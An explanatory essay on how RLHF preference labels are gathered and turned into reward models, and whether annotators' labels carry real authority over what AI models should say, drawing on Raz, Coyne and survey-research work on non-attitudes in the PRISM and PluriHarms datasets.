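# Whether annotators' preference labels can be authoritative about what people want

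## How preference labels are collected and used to train AI models

A preference label is a record of a person's judgment about an AI model's output. Most commonly, the person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay annotators to make many of these comparisons, then train the models to give more answers like the preferred ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first tune a model on example answers. They then use preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer by how likely annotators are to favour it. Finally, they tune the language model to produce answers that score well.

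Developers turned to this method because much of a chatbot's work has no answer key. A program can check a sum, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a condolence letter is kind or whether advice about a family quarrel is good. People can often tell, and they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well.

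Training AI with human feedback predates chatbots. Researchers first used it to teach software agents complex behaviour in control problems, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023). In 2019 a team applied it to language models by having people choose among four candidate texts. Later teams had people compare pairs instead, first for summaries and then for general questions. OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the training method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), the labels came from only 40 annotators, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI and then trained for the job.

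Labels like these are used to train models, and they are also the usual basis for claiming that a model follows people's idea of a good answer rather than the company's. That claim holds up only if a label can settle what people want, and a label may only be evidence of it.

### From a comparison to a label

A user asks a model what to do about a brother who wants to borrow $2,000 but has not repaid an earlier loan. The model generates two answers. Answer A warmly encourages the loan for the sake of the relationship. Answer B asks how much the user can afford to lose and suggests either refusing or making the money a gift. An annotator who has never met the user or the brother reads both answers and chooses one.

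Annotators often record their preferences on a graded scale. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no midpoint for a tie, while the public comparison site Arena lets people declare one. This difference has limited effect on training because developers usually discard the grades and train the reward model only on which answer won. Some annotators also rate single answers, say from 1 to 5, but developers mostly keep those ratings as supplementary data. Lambert cautions that the winning answer may not be right or even good, since annotators only judged it better than the alternative.

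Preference labels come from users as well as paid annotators. ChatGPT has shown its users two answers side by side and asked them to choose, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But professional workforces generate the datasets behind the most popular models. Even a small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early data while the two sides work out what they want. Buyers also want comparisons of answers from the current family of models, since labels on a different model's answers transfer less well. Developers therefore collect labels in rounds, and Meta used 14 rounds for Llama 2.

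Before any of this begins, buyer and vendor agree on written instructions, which are often long, cover corner cases and set priorities among qualities. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls these instructions the specification that shapes the labels, and says outsiders normally never see them. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT are an exception, because OpenAI published them and Lambert recovered a copy after the company deleted them. They contained pages of guidance on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert lists whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values as an open question. In the loan example, a click on B might reflect the annotator's own view of lending to family, or a rule in the instructions about financial advice.

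### From labels to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a modified final layer, so that it outputs a single number for a given prompt and answer. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, and P is the probability that an annotator picks A. If the scores are equal, P is one half. As r(A) increases relative to r(B), P approaches 1 without reaching it. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

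Suppose annotators compare the two loan answers 100 times and favour A in 75 of them. Fitting the model means finding the gap d = r(A) − r(B) that makes those labels most probable. This is the gap that maximises 75 ln P + 25 ln(1 − P), where P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The maximum is at P = 0.75, which gives exp(−d) = 1/3, so d = ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap would be ln 9, or about 2.20, if annotators had favoured A 90 times, and zero if they had split evenly.

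Score gaps add up, so the formula can predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If A leads B by 1.10 and B leads a third answer C by 1.10, then A leads C by 2.20, and the formula predicts that annotators would choose A over C nine times in ten. In real datasets, most pairs get only one label or a handful. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the whole collection of labels as probable as possible. In the process, the network picks up regularities that hold across many pairs, which let it score answers no annotator has read.

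The formula contains a single function r, with no index for the person who made the choice. Fitting it therefore treats every label as a noisy reading of one scale that all annotators share, even when they want different things. That scale has to combine many influences, including those Lambert lists: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, together with the annotator's psychology and culture and whatever the interface nudged the annotator towards.

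### From the score to the model

In the last step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this process tends to find odd texts that earn high scores for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and tune the model to maximise

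average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance measures how far the probabilities of the two models' answers have moved apart and β sets the price of moving. A little algebra shows how strongly this can amplify a label. At the exact optimum, the odds of the model giving answer A and not answer B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(d/β). With β at 0.1 and the gap at ln 3, the multiplier is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. A three-to-one split among annotators would become something close to a certainty in the model. Actual training stops well short of the optimum, but it pushes in that direction.

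Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability at the start of tuning, then puts that score into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on each label then adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run than the full procedure, but it needs the same labels and makes the same assumption of one shared scale.

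### Labels from machines, written principles and rubrics

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have found several ways to use fewer of them. The most direct is AI feedback, in which a language model, rather than a person, compares the two answers and supplies the label for the dataset. These labels cost a small fraction of what human labels cost.

A model that judges answers needs a standard, and developers can provide one in a constitution, a written statement of principles for how an AI system should behave. They can have a model compare answers against the constitution, or use it to criticise and rewrite its own answers. In the loan case, a principle about respecting the user's right to decide might count against an answer that lectures. The people who drafted the principle would then have influenced the outcome, whether or not any annotator agreed with them.

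Developers can often train models on mathematics and computer code without preference labels. A checker compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its program, and the developer bases the reward on the result. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that checking the outcome does not by itself determine what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length.

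Rubrics make open-ended work partly checkable too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for a particular prompt, each covering a distinct aspect of quality. The criteria for the loan question might be whether the answer accounts for the unpaid debt, mentions what the user can afford, and leaves the decision to the user. An AI judge assesses the answer on each criterion and combines the results into a reward.

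Human preference labels still matter in training the most capable models, despite all these substitutes, though outsiders cannot tell how much. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July 2026, Anthropic writes that it engages crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card also says that the later training stages aim for behaviour that matches the values in Claude's constitution, so Anthropic uses both labels and written principles. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the model's training material. It adds that chats may enter training when users press the feedback buttons or otherwise allow it, and that Anthropic also used text generated by AI models. Neither document gives the share of comparisons that came from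 people, and Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data as unknown for the latest models in general.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no checker exists. It cites work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. But some rubrics are themselves derived from preference labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which one component writes rubrics and another judges by them. Training rewards both components when the verdict matches a recorded preference.

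*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that general rubrics written in advance by people were barely better than chance at predicting which of two long research reports human judges favoured. Rubrics generated for each question did much better, and adding a reward for agreement with human preferences made them markedly better still at separating the favoured report from the other. Preference labels can therefore influence a model through rubrics, even if the model never trains on the labels directly. The researchers treated human preferences as the standard a rubric has to match, so the experiment cannot show that those preferences were sound.

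### The argument from labels to what people want

RLHF is appealing partly because it seems to spare developers from choosing values. An influential 2018 proposal, which Lambert and colleagues quote, described the approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that developers could supply enough feedback. On this view, a company can decide how its model should answer the user with the brother without taking a position on family loans, because it can ask annotators and follow their labels.

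In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in the standard pipeline: that each person has a preference about the answer, that the annotation task validly captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. These assumptions concern measurement. Treating labels as the final authority requires more, because even a perfect measurement of what some annotators prefer does not establish why their preferences should bind anyone else. The full argument for treating labels this way has six premises.

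1. The annotator has a preference to record. The click on A reports something about how the annotator regards the two answers, and not merely the need to click on something before the next task loads.
2. The preference reflects what that person wants or what is good for them. Expressed preferences, the things people pick or say they favour when asked, can come apart from what they would favour with relevant knowledge and clear thinking. Both can come apart from a person's interests, meaning what makes their life go better whether or not they favour it now.
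3. The annotator's position does not distort the preference. Low pay, fear of losing the work, an employer's instructions or a life with few options have not bent the answer away from what the annotator would otherwise have said.
4. Annotators can stand in for everyone affected. The people who clicked can speak for those who will use the model, and for people like the brother, who never use it but live with the advice.
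5. Aggregation keeps what mattered. The rule that turns many people's labels into one training signal, in the standard case the Bradley-Terry fit, preserves whatever gave the separate labels their claim to be followed.
6. The result gives developers a reason to follow it even where they disagree.

The final premise distinguishes authority from information. Suppose a developer concludes that the annotators behind the 75 labels for answer A were swayed by its warm tone and overlooked the unpaid debt. If labels are only evidence, they count because they are likely to be right, so a developer with good grounds to think them wrong may set them aside. But if annotators have practical authority, their decision is a reason to act whether or not it is correct, and the developer can't overrule them just by having better judgment about loans.

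## What it would mean for a label to have authority

Practical authority is easiest to see in law. A driver on an empty highway must obey a posted limit of 55 miles an hour even if 65 would be safe. The limit gives the driver a reason to slow down, as a limit of 50 or 60 would have. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such reasons content-independent because they depend on who issued the rule and whether it took the proper form, not on the merits of what it requires. Most theorists agree that a legitimate authority's directives give people content-independent reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004).

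If the 75 labels for answer A in the loan example carry this kind of authority, the developer has a reason to train the model towards A, and would have had an equally good reason to train it towards B if the vote had gone the other way.

Authority is different from expertise, popularity and power. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, and that reason disappears if the patient learns that the laboratory mixed up the samples. The fact that most people like an answer may be worth knowing, but a publisher who turns down a likely bestseller has not disobeyed anyone. Philosophers call a government a de facto authority if people generally obey it because they think it has a right to rule, whether or not it has that right. Annotators plainly have some power, since their clicks change what a model tells its users, but a bug in the training code can also do that, and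 a bug has no authority.

### When deferring makes sense

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz takes the central problem to be how anyone could justify subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities earn their position by helping people do what they already had reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions. The normal justification thesis requires that people conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by working those reasons out themselves. The independence condition requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it oneself. For example, someone who would choose a spouse badly may still have good reason to make the choice themselves.

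Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members want the marina to run well, and the board is better placed to judge what that takes, so they have a reason to follow the rule even if they can't see the point. The rule also replaces some of their own reasons. A member who thinks an inflatable slide would do no harm today should not weigh that against the ban, because the board has ideally already considered it. Raz calls this pre-emption, and it has limits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's order may displace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the work is dangerous or immoral.

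On this account, annotators would have authority over a developer if the developer produced better answers by always following their labels than by overruling them whenever it felt sure. That could well be true, since a small team of designers may share blind spots. But the developer would have to know it, and Placani doubts that people can always tell whether an authority meets this condition. The standard of good judgment may be too vague, and the value of deciding for oneself may not be comparable with the value of deciding well. Advice about lending to a brother has both problems, and the developer has no set of correct answers to check its overrides against.

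Even passing the test might not be enough. Darwall, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), argues that helping people comply better with their reasons is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A client may be wise to follow a financial adviser on every loan, but does not wrong the adviser by ignoring the advice. Similarly, annotators could be excellent judges and still have no grounds for complaint when a firm discards their labels. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* makes a related argument that the normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. A town council's vote seems to bind residents partly because they had a say in electing the council, even if a panel of planners would have chosen better. On these views, annotators would need some standing of their own, beyond a record of good judgment, to have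 authority.

### Three roles for annotators

Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators that developers tend to conflate. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. In the evidence role, they supply independent information, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they decide how the system should behave, and their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if it doesn't persuade the developer of anything. Each role requires annotation to be run differently.

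| Role | Whom to select | A suitable question | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' answers, or with each other | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Measure agreement among annotators | Usually a single verdict |
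| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Use neither the designers' answers nor agreement among annotators | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Use neither the designers' answers nor agreement among annotators | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

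The columns on checking and combining follow from what disagreement means in each role. If a question has one right answer, two annotators who disagree can't both be right, but a majority of independent, fairly reliable judges will usually find the answer, as the Condorcet jury theorem predicts. If the labels are meant to show the range of opinion in a community, disagreement is part of the result. If a group has authority, its members can disagree and still reach a decision, as legislatures often do.

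Suppose a user asks a model to explain a verse from a rap song, and the answer quotes the verse with a slur intact. Of 100 annotators, 60 call the answer offensive, but the designers think quoting the word is fine.

If the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgment, the 60 have made a mistake. The designers can correct the labels, add the case to the instructions and stop hiring people who keep getting it wrong. They have no reason not to, because the labels were only meant to reproduce the designers' view.

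If the annotators are supplying evidence, the designers have to ask what it is evidence of. Offensiveness may be partly a matter of harm, and the people the slur targets may notice harms that outsiders miss, as standpoint theorists would expect. The designers should then find out who made up the 60 per cent who found the answer offensive, and what they know. Coyne instead treats the use of offensive words from popular music as a question of community standards. On that view, the 60 per cent figure is itself the result, provided that the pool resembles the community. The designers would be right to discount it if they learned that every annotator was over 50. Even with a representative pool, they would still have to decide what to do about an answer that most people find offensive and a large minority do not.

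If the annotators have authority, the designers must train the model to follow the majority's vote, even if they think the majority prudish, as long as its view of offensiveness is reasonable. The wording of the question then matters a great deal, because someone who clicks "offensive" has not yet decided that the model should never quote the word. For annotators in this role, Coyne suggests asking whether the answer is offensive enough that the system should not be able to produce it.

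A dataset would record the same 60 clicks in every case, so nobody could tell from the labels alone which role the annotators had. If the instructions are vague, the annotators may not know either, and some will guess at company policy while others give their own opinion or what they think is the public's. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators disagree so often, though this still needs testing.

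One group can sometimes hold two roles at once. In a comparison Coyne takes from the philosopher David Estlund, juries command compliance both because they tend to reach true verdicts and because a random process selects them. Extension and evidence usually compete, but one group can provide both if the designers only want to follow the community's view. No group can hold both authority and extension, because it cannot decide independently of the designers while trying to reproduce what the designers would say.

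### What two early pipelines asked of annotators

Two papers from 2022 described their annotators' work in enough detail to classify it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, said that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". It also named the annotators and OpenAI's customers as influences, and said it was not claiming that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

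The hiring process fits that description. The researchers marked a set of texts for sensitive content and ranked several answers from a model by quality, then measured how closely applicants' judgments matched their own. The cut-off was about 75 per cent agreement on each test, though the team applied it loosely. The researchers also graded applicants' written answers to sensitive requests out of seven, looking for an average of about six. After hiring, they answered the annotators' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room.

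The researchers also set the annotators' priorities. While collecting training data, they told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations they reversed the order. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could have labelled the same pair of answers in opposite ways.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, but one of its hiring practices does not fit that classification. The team asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for, and used the answers in hiring. That makes sense if annotators will supply knowledge the designers lack, but not if their job is to copy the designers.

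Anthropic's researchers took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to test training techniques rather than define good behaviour, so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They recruited highly rated US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and looked closely at the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 per cent of the data. They chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations with the model were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter workers by agreement. When they later compared about 320 labels, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

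Coyne classifies the labels from this pipeline as evidence, citing the researchers' hope that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would do as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. That seems right, although 20 people is a small number for this purpose. Bai and colleagues had told workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. If the labels are only evidence, finding that an address doesn't work is a reason to discount a label that favoured the answer containing it.

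Coyne also criticises Anthropic for running a Slack channel to discuss hard cases, arguing that it mixed the researchers' judgment into the workers'. This criticism is weaker because Bai and colleagues, in their account of recruiting workers, describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

Neither team treated its annotators as authorities. Bai and colleagues say they avoided the question of how deployed models ought to behave, and that researchers should not settle it alone. They suggest that an independent organisation with a wider set of stakeholders might one day produce the data.

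### Screening for agreement and the shifting of blame

In the case of the quoted slur, suppose that a firm has 100 applicants and that 60 of them would object to the answer. The firm gives them all a test on similar cases and grades them by how well they match the designers' opinions. Of the 60 objectors, 50 fail, as do 5 of the other 40. That leaves 45 people, 35 of whom, or 78 per cent, share the designers' view. The firm can now promise never to overrule its annotators and give up very little, because the test has already removed most of the people who would have decided against it.

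Screening annotators for agreement with the designers defeats a claim to authority, because a decision belongs to the annotators only if they can reach one the designers would not have made. Coyne points out that coaching annotators with worked examples and overriding them when they stray have the same effect. A test of competence need not, since turning away people who click at random or can't read the language doesn't settle any contested question in advance. But a test does undermine the annotators' authority when its answer key is the designers' own opinion on the matter the annotators are supposed to decide.

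There is some evidence that OpenAI's screening made little difference. The InstructGPT team hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without screening them, and this group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the first. Its members agreed with one another slightly more often, 77 per cent of the time compared with 73 per cent for the screened group. But these figures average over all kinds of requests, most of them uncontroversial, so they could easily hide a difference over slurs or politics. Authority also depends on who had the power to decide, so the screened group's labels would not gain it just by matching what unscreened annotators would have chosen.

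A developer that misdescribes the annotators' role can also escape blame. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering", adapting the idea of "agency laundering" from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham. A firm might announce that human annotators decided what counts as offensive when it wrote the definition, hired people who agreed with it and corrected the rest. If users later complain about a slur, the firm can point to the annotators, and some of the blame then appears to fall on people who had no real power to decide otherwise. The InstructGPT paper is not an example, because it openly states whose preferences the model was trained to follow.

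Real delegation can honestly shift some responsibility. A developer that follows a panel of toxicologists on a dosage question can say it had good reason not to interfere, but it still has to answer for choosing the panel and the question. Coyne sees this dispersal of responsibility as a reason to prefer the extension role, which keeps the developer fully accountable for what its model does.

### How much annotators decide in practice

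Annotators can have a lot of influence without having authority. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude annotators have in deciding which output is better. The paper compares this with the discretion of judges, who also apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw and choose between conflicting principles. But legal precedents build up slowly, case by case, which allows time for review and correction. An annotator records only a click, and its effects can spread across millions of conversations as soon as a company releases the model.

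To measure this latitude, Buyl and colleagues used two sets of safety labels: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech, from a project on public input into AI constitutions. For each pair of answers, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which answer followed each principle better, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured one answer over the other, or all the principles that did favoured the same answer.

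When the principles agreed, the human label contradicted them 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's data. In the other dataset, the rate was 14 to 20 per cent, depending on whether annotators judged safety, helpfulness or overall preference. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary and compare current practice to a "kangaroo court".

That verdict is too harsh for the evidence. Anthropic's workers never saw these 21 principles, and the researchers had told them to use their own judgment. When a worker's label conflicts with GPT-4o's reading of someone else's list, the worker may have clicked carelessly, but may also have had a good reason that the list omits, or GPT-4o may have made a mistake. GPT-4o's own choices between the answers went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, but Buyl and colleagues note that this is no sign of better judgment, because GPT-4o had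 also supplied the consensus.

The cases where principles conflicted are more informative, because the principles didn't determine the label and the annotators had to choose. In Anthropic's data, annotators tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over being helpful or protecting free speech. Buyl and colleagues connect this with the dataset's focus on avoiding harm. So although the annotators had wide latitude in each case, the researchers had shaped the overall pattern when they designed the task.

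The annotators' priorities were also partly lost during training. Buyl and colleagues ranked the 21 principles by how often each prevailed when principles conflicted, then counted the pairs that annotators and models ranked in opposite orders. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's data reversed 14 and 21 per cent of the pairs. Two small language models tuned with those reward models reversed 71 and 44 per cent, no better than before tuning. The researchers asked the language models which answer they preferred, and a model's reply may differ from how it writes. Still, a developer that had promised to obey its annotators would need to check that the model reflected their decisions.

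### Whether a firm's contractors can hold authority over it

Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no authority. A group might have it, but only if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the firm consents to be bound. Some philosophers think this kind of selection can give lawmakers legitimacy, and Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". One objection is that annotators answer to the designers who hire them. Coyne replies that institutions often create bodies with power over themselves, such as independent government agencies, and that designers can likewise set up the process and then stay out of it.

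Being paid and instructed by a firm does not in itself prevent annotators from having authority. Two companies in a dispute can hire an arbitrator, agree on the question and split the fee, and the ruling still binds them both. Judges have authority even though they apply statutes they did not write. The arbitrator's position is protected because neither company can fire the arbitrator for an unfavourable ruling. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes Raz's view that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". In ordinary labelling the decision stays with the firm, which can discard a batch, rewrite the instructions, hire different people or train less heavily on the results. Bai and colleagues, for instance, left out every comparison in which the worker had marked the weakest available preference. They had sensible reasons to drop near-ties, but they, rather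 than the workers, decided which judgments would count.

Coyne is therefore right that contractors could hold authority over a firm, but it would take an unusual contract. The firm would have to fix the questions in advance, give up the power to replace people because of their answers, and commit to training on the result. Someone outside the firm would need to check that it kept to these terms. Neither of the 2022 papers describes such an arrangement.

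The firm's consent could help give labels authority. Consent works much like a promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and firms can make promises. But Coyne admits that developers seldom consent explicitly, and proposes to infer their consent from how they design the role and word the instructions. That is a weak basis for a binding duty. The philosopher A. John Simmons holds that conduct counts as tacit consent only if everyone understands it that way, if it is clear how and when to consent, and if refusing is neither difficult nor too harmful to whoever refuses. A firm can refuse easily enough, but the shared understanding is missing, since a company that asks "which answer is better?" has not told anyone that it will obey the reply.

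Even the firm's explicit consent would bind only the firm. It can give up its freedom to choose how the model answers questions about family loans, but it cannot consent for the user or the brother. Any authority the annotators have to decide for those two must come from another source.

Coyne also gives an argument for letting companies decide some things without consulting anyone, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Companies own their models and have an interest in their reputation, and perhaps in free speech. This argument is persuasive for matters of style but weakens as the effects on other people grow. A restaurant owner may choose the menu alone, but not how much smoke the neighbours breathe. Even where a firm has the right to choose a chatbot's tone, that right does not show that people want that tone, and neither do labels from annotators who copied the firm's taste.

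Coyne recommends dividing the work by type of question. Designers would set the style, knowledgeable annotators would check medication doses, a sample of the community would report what it finds offensive, and a representative group would decide how the model handles political controversy. One of Coyne's examples of controversy is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. A representative group might have authority over whether the model addresses the subject, but its vote could not change who won or give anyone a reason to believe a false answer.

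Someone also has to decide which questions go to which group, and whose answer prevails when the groups conflict. Coyne says the same three roles apply to that decision. If the firm makes the decision alone, it can take a question away from a group whose answers it dislikes, so the group has authority only as long as the firm allows.

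## Whether a label records a preference at all

If annotators had no view on the answers they compared, a firm could promise to obey them and still learn nothing about what people want. An annotator comparing a warm answer and a cautious one about lending money to relatives must choose one, even if they have never thought about the question and don't care. The dataset records that choice the same way as one made by somebody who lost money lending to a brother.

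Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI developers should borrow their methods.

### How a click can miss a preference

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea in 1964, using surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65 per cent took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. People's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the second answers should have been better predictors. Converse inferred that some people held a firm view and the rest answered more or less at random. On that model, only about 30 per cent had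 a firm view on the typical question, because half of the other 70 per cent would match their earlier answer by chance. Researchers can therefore check for non-attitudes by asking the same person the same question again, after enough time for them to forget their earlier answer.

People who do care about a question may still work out their answer only when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than consulting a complete ranking of their options. That is why someone can choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. An annotator might favour answer A after thinking about family and answer B after thinking about debt. Researchers detect this by changing the wording but not the substance. They can also change the order of the answers to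 identify annotators who always click the one on the left.

A preference formed on the spot can still be a good one. Jurors have no opinion of the defendant before the trial, and no one faults them for forming one from the evidence. The problem arises when something irrelevant to the merits determines the preference.

Annotators may also have firm preferences about different things. When a task asks which answer is more helpful, one person may look for information, another for emotional support and another for practical steps. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Repeating the question won't reveal the problem, because each annotator will give the same answer again. Researchers have to interview annotators about how they understood the question, or test whether people from different groups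 who otherwise judge alike respond differently to a particular item. If annotators disagree because their values differ, a developer might adapt the model to each user, but if they interpreted "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

### Scores that change between similar items

Most preference datasets do not allow these checks, because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close to allowing them. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbots' replies in live conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (the greatest potential harm).

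Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in each dataset. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

Both figures overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical replies. In the rest, the chatbot had written something different, and people may have had good reason to score the two replies differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers thought one request was worse than the other. In roughly 106 of the 240 inconsistent results, people scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

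The clearest sign of a non-attitude is a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello", a greeting with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An opinion about greetings seems unlikely to explain those scores. But they may instead reflect the other replies on screen, since PRISM's participants often saw several models' replies at once, and a plain greeting looks better beside a broken reply than beside a charming one.

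That greeting is one of 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the breakdown can't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The scores alone don't separate the categories either. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about that kind of content, so they classified all 18 cases of small talk that way. They regard this pattern as support for their scheme, but it partly follows from how they defined the category.

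Three of the PluriHarms pairs give a cleaner test of wording because both requests ask for essentially the same thing, though only one researcher judged this. On these pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. People were most consistent (89 per cent) about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, but this would be expected because the average score was only 6 out of 100. They were least consistent (58 per cent) about two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one person gave 100 to one wording and 0 to the other.

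### Whether inconsistent annotators change the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the requests in PluriHarms. This does not prove that non-attitudes distort what a model learns, because nobody in PluriHarms rated a request twice and the researchers had to measure inconsistency differently. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation they would expect in a random set of the same person's scores. Annotators in the lower half on this ratio counted as consistent, and on average they rated requests 13.2 points more harmful than the others did.

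To see whether this mattered, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and checked whether a majority scored each request above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure seems to add the two together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on only about 11 per cent of requests. Li and colleagues had also deliberately filled the dataset with borderline requests, where a shift of a few points can change the majority. Some verdicts would differ between any two panels of five, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

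The flips also don't show that the filtered verdicts are truer. Li and colleagues wrote requests at eleven levels of harm, so scores within a theme should vary, and someone whose scores vary a lot may be drawing distinctions that others miss.

A ceiling effect may also contribute to the link between consistency and severity. Suppose two annotators rank ten requests in the same order, and five of the ten concern child harm. The milder annotator scores those five 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the rest 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The harsher one adds 30 points to everything, but the scale stops at 100, so the child-harm scores become 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The inconsistency ratio for that theme is then 0.38 for the mild annotator and 0.17 for the harsh one, who looks more than twice as consistent only because of the limit on the scale. Dividing by each person's own variation does not remove the effect,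 because the ceiling compresses scores in the most dangerous themes more than elsewhere. Mild annotators can reach the floor at zero, which would have the opposite effect, so we would need to analyze the individual scores to know how much of the link is real.

### Choices that people fail to recognise

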